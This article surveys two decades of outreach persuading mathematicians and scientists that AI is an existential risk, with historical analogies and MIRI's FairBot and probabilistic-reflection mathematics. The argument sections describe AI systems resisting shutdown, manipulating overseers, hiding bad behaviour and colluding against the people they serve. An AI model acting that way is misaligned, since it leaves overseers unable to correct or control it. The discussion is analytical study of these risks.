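# Persuading scientists, mathematicians and philosophers that AI could be an existential risk: the outreach and its effects on research

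## What are advocates trying to change, and by what means?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or leave humanity with permanently and drastically worse prospects. Since about 2000, a loose collection of writers, researchers, charities and donors has tried to convince academics that this risk deserves serious attention, and to recruit them to reduce it. These advocates have approached mathematicians, computer scientists, natural scientists and philosophers. They want more work on AI safety, which is research on preventing harm from AI systems. This includes alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

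### The argument

Suppose engineers build a system that plans and acts better than people do, but its goal differs from the one they intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off or rewrites its instructions. A system that plans well therefore has reason to gather resources and resist correction, even if it has no hatred of people. If it is capable enough to succeed, people lose control of their future and may not get it back.

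Most parts of the argument date from the 2000s and early 2010s, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023). Steve Omohundro proposed that goal-seeking systems would develop "drives" such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so greater intelligence alone will not make a system kinder. His stock example is a superintelligence (a system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) that is told to make paperclips and turns the Earth into a factory for them.

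Nate Soares and colleagues examined an off switch for a system that maximises a numerical score, or utility, and found problems however shutdown is scored. If shutdown scores too low, the system resists it, and if it scores too high, the system has reason to make its overseers press the switch. According to Burden et al.'s summary, tuning the score so that the system is indifferent to shutdown gives it an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

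Critics have disputed nearly every step. Ben Garfinkel points out that most possible aeroplane designs leave at least one window open, but designers avoid building them. He argues that we can likewise infer little about the systems people will choose to build from the fact that most possible goals would lead a system to seek power. Burden et al. think the evidence here is unclear. Engineers may have time to notice and correct bad behaviour in weaker systems, but only if progress is gradual and the systems do not learn to hide it. Eric Drexler envisaged advanced AI arriving as many bounded services rather than as a single general agent. Burden et al. reply that general agents would probably be more competitive economically, so somebody would eventually build them.

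They conclude that the argument is at least plausible, and cite one careful evaluation that put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. So the case rests on multiplying a modest probability by enormous stakes, a form of reasoning that plenty of people dislike. The post *The role of academia in AI safety* warns that the emphasis on quantities can leave newcomers feeling "Pascal mugged", or pressured by a tiny chance of a vast loss. Its writer felt that way on first hearing the argument.

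The argument is also about future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios noted, however, that there had been recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

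Some advocates warn of dangers other than a runaway agent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists "rogue AIs" beside malicious use, competitive races and organisational accidents. The mathematician Lionel Levine stresses gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to delegate to systems they do not understand, until companies, states and armies consist mostly of AI agents and drift away from what humans value. This variety matters for outreach because a listener who finds the paperclip story silly may still find one of the other dangers worrying.

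### From early warnings to organisations

The worry is much older than the campaign. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, would design even better ones. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

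None of this amounted to a research programme. Turing admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on machine intelligence, but he defended conjectures because "they suggest useful lines of research". Decades later the subject still had a fringe reputation. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees placed the futurists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe", and compared belief in a coming technological singularity to belief in the Rapture.

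Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It first aimed to build safe advanced AI, and later turned to the dangers of AI that others might build. Its main public platform was the Singularity Summit, held annually from 2006 to 2012 according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute said the summits brought its mission to thousands of people. After the 2012 summit, it handed the event to Singularity University and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its strategy for 2013, MIRI (2013) planned less public outreach and more mathematics. It doubted that further outreach was worth much and thought two university centres could do it better.

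In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it would leave most public outreach to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and three organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute at MIT. Bostrom founded the Oxford institute in 2005 to study humanity's largest questions, including threats from advanced AI, and it closed in 2024. The Cambridge centre was already in the news by November 2012. The Future of Life Institute, which existed by the middle of 2014, went on to hold a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 and run a grant programme for AI safety.

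Substantial philanthropic funding began with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. After a brief exploratory study, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it made the subject a major priority in 2016. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and his co-authors worked, was publishing by 2023. It mostly addresses researchers who run experiments on AI systems, but it wrote its *Overview* for the general public.

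MIRI itself later shifted back towards policy and outreach. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for technical research would have the right skills.

### Why academics

Advocates wanted academics for their authority and for their labour. MIRI said that the Oxford and Cambridge centres had "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". Academic authority still matters to advocates in 2026, when AI companies talk about catastrophe themselves and many listeners discount what they say as marketing. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), the Oxford mathematician Ben Green responds to that suspicion by saying that mathematicians can see the speed of progress independently, perhaps more clearly than other scientists can. An academic with no stake in an AI company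 is a useful witness because they are harder to accuse of self-interest.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2016, Karnofsky wrote that there was little overlap between the organisations working on AI risk and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI research. He wanted leading researchers to take leading roles in this work, but thought their fields gave them little incentive to do so. Earlier, some advocates had preferred independent institutes to universities. *The role of academia in AI safety* attributes this preference to a belief that academia was not ready to create the field of AI safety.

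By 2026 some advocates were at least as worried about where academics were already going to work. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports the mathematician Xiaoyu He's argument that academia is one of the AI laboratories' main sources of people, and that many unsolved safety problems are substantively mathematical. On this view, mathematicians can help reduce the danger or hasten it. *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a mathematician's post on the forum LessWrong, gave priority to stopping colleagues from joining frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, before they had heard the basic case for danger. It described this as easier than recruiting them to alignment, which it called "a stretch goal".

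### Opinion and research agenda

Advocates want to change both what researchers believe about the danger of AI and what they work on, though either can change without the other. People often state their belief as a number called p(doom), their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The questions that a person, group or field chooses to pursue are called a research agenda.

Someone can put effort into AI safety without expecting disaster, as Karnofsky did. His rough impression in 2016 was that a globally catastrophic AI accident was not highly likely overall. As a funder, he still planned to give the cause more senior staff time than any other, because the stakes were so large. A working scientist could take up the problem even while thinking extinction is a fantasy, because the case for working on it need not mention extinction. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised,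 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt said he would motivate the problem to colleagues by arguing that poorly engineered systems have bad outcomes and people rely more and more on autonomous systems, so we need to learn how to avoid unacceptable software errors.

It is just as easy to find people who fear AI but do not act on that fear. The LessWrong poster reports bringing about 20 friends, colleagues and students to a p(doom) above 5%, mostly through private conversation. Some colleagues now ask "So what should I do now?", and the poster has no good answer. This is one person's account of people who already trusted them, so it is weak evidence about mathematicians at large, but it clearly shows people becoming worried before they have a plan of work. Karnofsky had found a milder version of this ten years earlier. He and his staff requested 35 conversations with AI researchers and got 25.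 Most of the researchers they spoke to seemed broadly sympathetic, and most had spent no significant time on the question. A few prominent researchers whom they expected to be sceptical declined to talk, which probably made the sample more sympathetic than the field.

Sometimes both change. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, left academic mathematics to work on safety at OpenAI. But a move to an AI company is weak evidence of such a change by itself. The LessWrong poster complains that other leading mathematicians are joining these companies "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes".

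### Five channels

Argument is the most direct channel. Someone reads a book, hears a talk or has a long conversation, and is convinced by the reasoning. MIRI used to send short expository papers to dozens of personal contacts each month. Repeating an argument takes little effort in print but much more in person, and the LessWrong poster suspects that argument worked on those 20 people only because of existing rapport. Argument also leaves people to decide what to do once they are convinced.

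Advocates also turn worries about AI into precise questions and give them to people who like such questions. MIRI explained in 2013 that arguments about AI strategy struggle in academia because they are speculative and depend on assumptions that other researchers may not share, whereas a mathematician can grasp a crisp problem quickly and work on it "whether or not they think it’s a socially important problem". As evidence, it offered a draft result on its blog, on which the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented within hours. This showed that the method could get attention, but not that it could produce a research programme. Advocates still use it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states openly that the purpose is to recruit mathematicians, and sorts the open problems by mathematical field so that readers can easily find those in their own.

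Funders try to use money to change researchers' incentives about what to study. If a field gives no credit for work on AI risk, a grant, an academic centre or a fellowship can partly compensate, and steady funding over many years can let a new speciality develop its own teachers and students. People call this field-building. Karnofsky thought that increasing the number of technically strong people thinking about the risks could be worthwhile even if the first projects came to nothing. He also thought that promoting lines of research without the support of leading researchers might make people take the whole subject less seriously. When Open Philanthropy co-funded the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015, an expert panel reviewed the proposals, and Karnofsky says his organisation would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing.

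Endorsements by eminent colleagues are meant to persuade people who will never work through the argument themselves and who look instead at who believes it. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the pace of AI development. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, published Green's announcement on his blog and said he supported the letter, but he was not eligible to sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry. The organisers evidently cared about the signatories' independence as well as their fame. The letter was also meant to reach people outside mathematics. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* quotes its request that the Society press the case on government and the media.

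Advocates use training and jobs to change who is in the field. Training can reach people before they have a research agenda to give up. MIRI's *2014 summer matching challenge* (2014) mentions MIRI's support for SPARC, a programme that taught gifted young mathematicians and introduced them to effective altruism and global catastrophic risks. A more recent scheme, Praxis, sought people who had already proven their talent in another area. Its organisers invited champion debaters to two days of talks on AI safety, then helped those who were interested with applications. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* presents Praxis as a model and asks whether it would work for mathematicians and physicists. A job then gives people who have been persuaded a salary and colleagues.

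### What would have happened anyway

If a field has changed after twenty years of outreach, the advocates' share of the credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe that second outcome, and AI itself kept improving, which is an obvious rival explanation for the apparent effect of every channel.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, two years after the start of the deep learning boom, in which large neural networks began to outperform older methods. Burden et al. credit both with drawing in talent and funding, and say only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth that followed. The effects of advocacy and AI progress are also hard to separate in the Royal Society letter. Its signatories mention warnings from former employees of AI companies, but say they don't dismiss those warnings as hype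 because AI models have become more capable in the signatories' own subject. Advocates may have influenced how the signatories interpreted that evidence.

It is no easier to divide credit for the research. In the discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one commenter guessed that people in the effective altruism movement had done about 70% of the field's work, weighted by value, but conceded that the counterfactuals are hard to evaluate. That figure depends almost entirely on whose work the commenter considers valuable, and someone who gave more weight to ordinary academic research on reliable software would arrive at a very different one.

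## What did earlier efforts to steer scientific fields show?

Organisations worried about AI have looked to older campaigns for guidance. In 2015 MIRI published two case studies by its research assistant Katja Grace. One was about the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep nuclear discoveries from Nazi Germany (summarised in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). The other, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), was about a 1975 meeting at which biologists drew up safety rules for their own experiments. People sometimes cited both as examples of scientists who foresaw a danger and dealt with it, and MIRI wanted to check whether that was true. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), by Luke Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy, examines how young fields grow or fail to grow.

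### Szilard's secrecy campaign

In 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled to England, began to wonder whether one neutron could make an atomic nucleus free two more, which would strike other nuclei and free four, and so on, releasing an enormous amount of energy. He patented this chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted money from the patent and found secrecy alien to science.

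Szilard's doubters were right about the physics. He did not know which nuclear process would sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work. But when news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard was better prepared than anyone to recognize that it might be the process he needed.

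A chain reaction would be possible only if each splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

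Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, to warn him that a request for secrecy might follow. No request came for weeks. Meanwhile, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect Fermi to publish first if they waited. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons, but they did not report how many.

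The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Szilard urged Fermi to hold their papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers. On 31 March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

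Many people agreed. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain, a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and the organisers enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep it secret, but he still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

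Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the group thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They also feared that someone else would publish first and that they could then lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a group in Washington had announced the French result first, so the secret already seemed to be out.

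Columbia then released its papers, and on 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. MIRI concludes that Joliot's publication caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart more cautiously describes the programmes as research into nuclear energy, and includes the Soviet Union only with a "perhaps".

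Szilard kept trying after war broke out. In 1940 he withheld one of his own papers on reactors and persuaded others to withhold theirs. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. A senior colleague at Columbia eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret too. German scientists made their own measurement later that year, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks publishing the right value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

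In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a discovery that was a step towards plutonium, without noticing its connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. The protests helped Gregory Breit, who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee had complete control over what American journals published on the subject. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but felt they were now "essentially on a war basis". In the spring of 1939 there was no war, and Szilard had weaker evidence and no official position. It is hard to say which of these held him back most.

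The campaign probably had little effect on the outcome of the war. MIRI judges that Szilard's efforts slowed the German project in expectation but may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein told Grace that the lasting result was the system for reviewing papers, which developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. He gives Szilard less credit for the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The letter led to a small committee, but British scientists did far more to convince American officials in 1941 that a bomb was practical. Szilard had influenced what was published, but Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue, in a report that Langosco (2022) reviews in *Linkpost*, that he and other Manhattan Project scientists failed to affect decisions about the bomb.

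### Asilomar

The biologists had an easier start, because the people raising the alarm were close to the experiments. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The obvious next step was to put this combined, or recombinant, DNA into living bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that this was dangerous, and Berg put the experiment on hold after talking to colleagues.

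In 1973 biologists learned of a much easier method, and participants at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy appointed a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on some kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Some scientists disagreed, but Grace found that everyone seems to have complied.

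The moratorium gave biologists time to prepare the meeting at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre that later gave its name to the 2017 Asilomar AI principles. Most participants were scientists from many countries, and a minority were lawyers, officials and journalists. Three of the five organisers won Nobel Prizes, one of them later that year. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda. They included the promise of the science as well as its risks, partly because they expected a meeting about risk alone to bore people. On the last night a law professor explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed anyone. This frightened his listeners and made them keener to produce rules.

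They ended the moratorium, agreed on four levels of precaution for different experiments, and identified a further class of experiments that scientists should not yet do. The precautions included physical barriers in the laboratory and weakened *E. coli* that biologists believed could not survive outside it. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but participants insisted on one and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly. James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against. Cohen later complained that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so.

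The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily. The agency relaxed the guidelines over the following years as a huge number of experiments produced no serious harm. In 1995 Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were no longer regulated and that good high schools taught some of them. Grace concluded that few constraints remained by 2015, although the geneticist George Church told her that every experiment still needed approval.

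Scientists coordinated successfully at Asilomar, but recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, so the episode doesn't show whether they would control a serious danger. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than biologists had thought. Grace finds it unclear whether the participants would have stopped much of their own research on moderate evidence of danger. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed people judging their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had affected his own work.

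### Nanotechnology, cryonics and bioethics

Szilard and Berg argued mainly with colleagues. Eric Drexler, who later proposed that advanced AI would arrive as many bounded services, took an earlier idea to the public. From the mid-1980s he promoted molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines called assemblers would position atoms precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Muehlhauser compared the history of nanotechnology with that of cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and found that both fields had grown unusually slowly. Only about 250 people had been cryopreserved since the practice began in the 1960s.

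Advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics wrote for a wide audience before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of the scientists whose help they most needed, chemists for nanotechnology and cryobiologists for cryonics. Those scientists resented that unproven ideas got more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in a lot of money.

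Cryobiologists responded by keeping the advocates of cryonics out. According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, who may be biased, they among other things changed their societies' bylaws to stop cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue.

Drexler popularised the term "nanotechnology" but more or less lost control of what it meant. When the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely excluded him and passed over his assemblers in favour of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology. Advocates for any new field could have the same problem if they popularise a label and funders then spend the money on something else.

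Muehlhauser is very uncertain that hostility made much difference in either case. Perhaps the claims about molecular assemblers and cryonic revival were so doubtful that politer advocates would have had no more success.

Bioethics, the success he studied most closely, also owed a lot to outsiders. From the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised ethical questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began to work on them full-time. Foundations paid for institutes such as the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and started a journal. When government commissions and courts took up these questions in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had done enough work to be recognised as the experts. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a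 course in medical ethics, but 84% of medical schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics by 1984.

Muehlhauser puts the early funding for bioethics at $10–20 million and thinks it probably played a major role, though he says the funders "got lucky" in how much changed. Many doctors found the bioethicists annoying, so an effort can succeed even if it irritates an established profession. But bioethicists could succeed by winning over courts, commissions and medical schools, without persuading doctors to change their own research. Drexler needed chemists to work on assemblers, so they had much more power to stop him.

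### What the cases predicted for AI

Grace asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, why AI safety efforts looked unpromising to him, and used his answers to compare those efforts with Asilomar. Both dealt with a fairly new danger that was complicated to predict and hard to learn about by trial and error, and many of the proposed remedies would be useful only if the danger was real. But many leading molecular biologists were worried about recombinant DNA, while AI researchers in 2015 rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also worried about experiments they could already do, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled spending little time on dangers five or more years away. AI safety advocates were preparing for systems that nobody had built, often fifteen years or more ahead. Asilomar is therefore poor evidence that scientists will respond to warnings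 like those about AI.

Szilard is a closer match, at least before 1939, when he was warning about a reaction nobody had observed. But he was a physicist, and once fission was known he could test the crucial point himself with a small apparatus. The early advocates of AI safety had no comparable experiment to run.

A reader of these histories in 2017 would have expected most AI researchers to stay unconvinced while the danger was hypothetical, and to become more receptive as the technology improved and respected insiders spoke up. They would also have expected funding to help, because Muehlhauser found that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as workshops, fellowships and new centres, often work. Voluntary restraint looked less promising. Szilard's first plan failed because one group refused to take part, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a consensus like Asilomar's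 would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests get involved, which is difficult in a field where companies train the most capable systems.

These predictions are tentative, partly because of how the organisations chose their cases. MIRI picked Szilard and Asilomar because people already cited them as successes. Scientists whose warnings have no effect are less likely to become famous, so the well-known cases probably make success look more common than it is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* counts only six cases that seem somewhat similar to AI development, including these two. As one might expect with so few cases, its list of favourable conditions closely matches Asilomar. The list includes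 a salient risk, a small field, a government that might step in, and support from journals and credentialed scientists.

Muehlhauser included failures, but he chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk as it looked in mid-2016 and partly because they had good sources. A field that collapsed quickly would have left fewer histories to read. Nanotechnology and cryonics both combined abrasive advocates with doubtful science, so he could not tell how much harm the abrasiveness did without comparing them to a field with equally abrasive advocates and sound science. MIRI had turned from outreach to mathematics before any of these studies appeared.

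## Can the problem be turned into mathematics that mathematicians will work on?

To recruit mathematicians with precise problems, MIRI first needed to find some, and it ran workshops to look for them and work on them.

Yudkowsky describes one of these workshops in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, arrived with an idea about self-reference in logic. He, Yudkowsky and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, spent the week proving that one version of it after another could not work. A day after the workshop was scheduled to end, they found a version that looked as if it might work. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at the impossibility results if they had not been trying to solve a problem about AI, and he hoped the story would help interest some mathematician.

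Participants at another workshop, in April 2013, developed the FairBot result described below. Volunteers ran local workshops under the name MIRIx, and discussions at one in Seattle led its host to write *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*. In October 2013 Christiano gave a talk on his idea at Harvard, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*.

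By late 2016 Andrew Critch, who worked on several of these problems, was meeting many mathematicians, logicians and theoretical computer scientists who wanted to know how they could contribute. He wrote *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016) for them. It began with two problems, one on defining "logical control" and one on bounded rationality. Critch chose to present them without justifying their relevance to controlling AI.

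### Two programs that cooperate

The FairBot result is a good example of what these workshops produced. It is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 2 and the cooperator gets less than 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once and can't observe each other, the standard conclusion is that both will defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

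The conclusion changes if the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. In the 1980s game theorists described a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no opponent can defect while CliqueBot cooperates. But CliqueBot is fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code would make the other defect.

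A better program would look at what its opponent does. It could simulate the opponent, but if the opponent is also simulating it, neither program finishes. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot that looks for a proof instead. FairBot cooperates if the standard axioms of whole-number arithmetic prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

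Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved rules out mutual defection.

Write □φ for the statement "there is a proof of φ". Arithmetic can express this statement because a proof can be coded as a number. Löb's theorem is:

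If the axioms prove □φ → φ, then they prove φ.

The condition is hard to meet, even though it seems obvious that anything with a proof is true. Löb's theorem implies that the axioms can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" for a particular φ only when they can already prove φ itself. If φ is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's result that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

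The proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. A standard construction gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then there is also a proof of the fact that ψ has a proof.
2. Putting these together gives a proof of φ. So □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
4. But this is exactly what ψ says, so we have just proved ψ. Therefore □ψ is true, and φ follows.

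Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot has a proof that the other will cooperate, so each cooperates. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the axioms prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, the axioms also prove φ, and both programs cooperate. The outcome is cooperation rather than defection because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default.

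Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving this. They also give a version of the proof that treats the two programs as different. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". The programs are written so that □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" were provable, A and B would each be provable, so both would be true, and Löb's theorem applies again. So FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, as do some that use different axioms.

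FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and get more. The paper therefore introduces PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof using the original axioms plus the assumption that they are consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot would defect against that program, because FairBot defects only when there is no proof of cooperation, and inconsistent axioms would prove everything. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. The paper did not find a best program of this type, and it describes several obstacles to even defining one usefully.

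Levine, whose 2026 invitation to mathematicians tells the FairBot story at length, thinks AI agents that deal with one another may be able to inspect each other far more fully than people can. They might then cooperate in situations where people would not, but they might also collude against the people they work for, possibly without anyone noticing. The theorem is therefore relevant to AI safety, but it applies to short programs with unlimited time to search for proofs, which are very different from any AI system that a company sells.

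### Probability instead of truth

The idea that Christiano brought to the workshop came from a worry about AI systems that modify themselves. Suppose a system will only build a successor if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. Roughly, a mathematical system can only prove that weaker systems are sound. So if the designer implements this requirement in the most obvious way, each generation has to use a weaker mathematical system than the one before.

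Tarski's 1936 theorem is a closely related obstacle. It shows that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a predicate that applies to exactly those of its own sentences that are true. If it did, it could express the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true. In March 2013, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* announced what it called a "loophole" in this theorem. The paper, later titled *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, replaces truth with probability.

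Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner assigns to the sentence φ, and let 'φ' be the name of that sentence, so that the reasoner can talk about its own probabilities. The paper's reflection principle says that for all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

In words, if the probability of φ is between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it is. Yudkowsky's example of how this avoids the paradox uses the sentence G, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%".

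If the reasoner gave G a probability above 30%, the principle would make it certain of that, and therefore certain that G was false, so it would have to give G a probability of 0. If it gave G less than 30%, it would be certain that G was true and would have to give G a probability of 1. The only possibility left is exactly 30%.

That would still be a contradiction if the reasoner knew that the figure was exactly 30%, because it would then be certain that G was false. But the principle only makes it certain about ranges of values. The reasoner is sure that the probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but gives about a 30% chance that it is slightly below 30% and about a 70% chance that it is slightly above. Tarski's theorem still holds, since the language still has no truth predicate, only a probability function that can describe itself with an error as small as anyone likes.

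The paper uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists. It assigns to each possible P the set of all probability functions that are certain of the correct ranges for P. A fixed point is a P that is in its own set, so it is certain of the correct ranges for itself. The proof does not give a way to compute such a P.

The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote about the draft twice, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that interest from Baez and Gowers had made them considerably more confident in MIRI. The commenter expected good results to attract better mathematicians, who would produce more results. Another commenter had never expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically noteworthy. The discussion also served partly as peer review. A reader noticed that the main theorem was trivial as stated because it covered the wrong set of sentences, although the proof established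 the stronger claim. One of the authors thanked the reader and promised a corrected version.

Its usefulness for AI was less clear. Another commenter found it interesting as mathematics but did not see why it was relevant to safety. Some readers tried to apply it to simple decisions and got stuck. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain payoff of 5 and a gamble with an expected payoff of 9. The reflection principle does not stop the agent from taking the 5, because an agent that is certain it won't gamble can believe almost anything about what would happen if it did. Yudkowsky himself said the original obstacle to self-modification remained unresolved.

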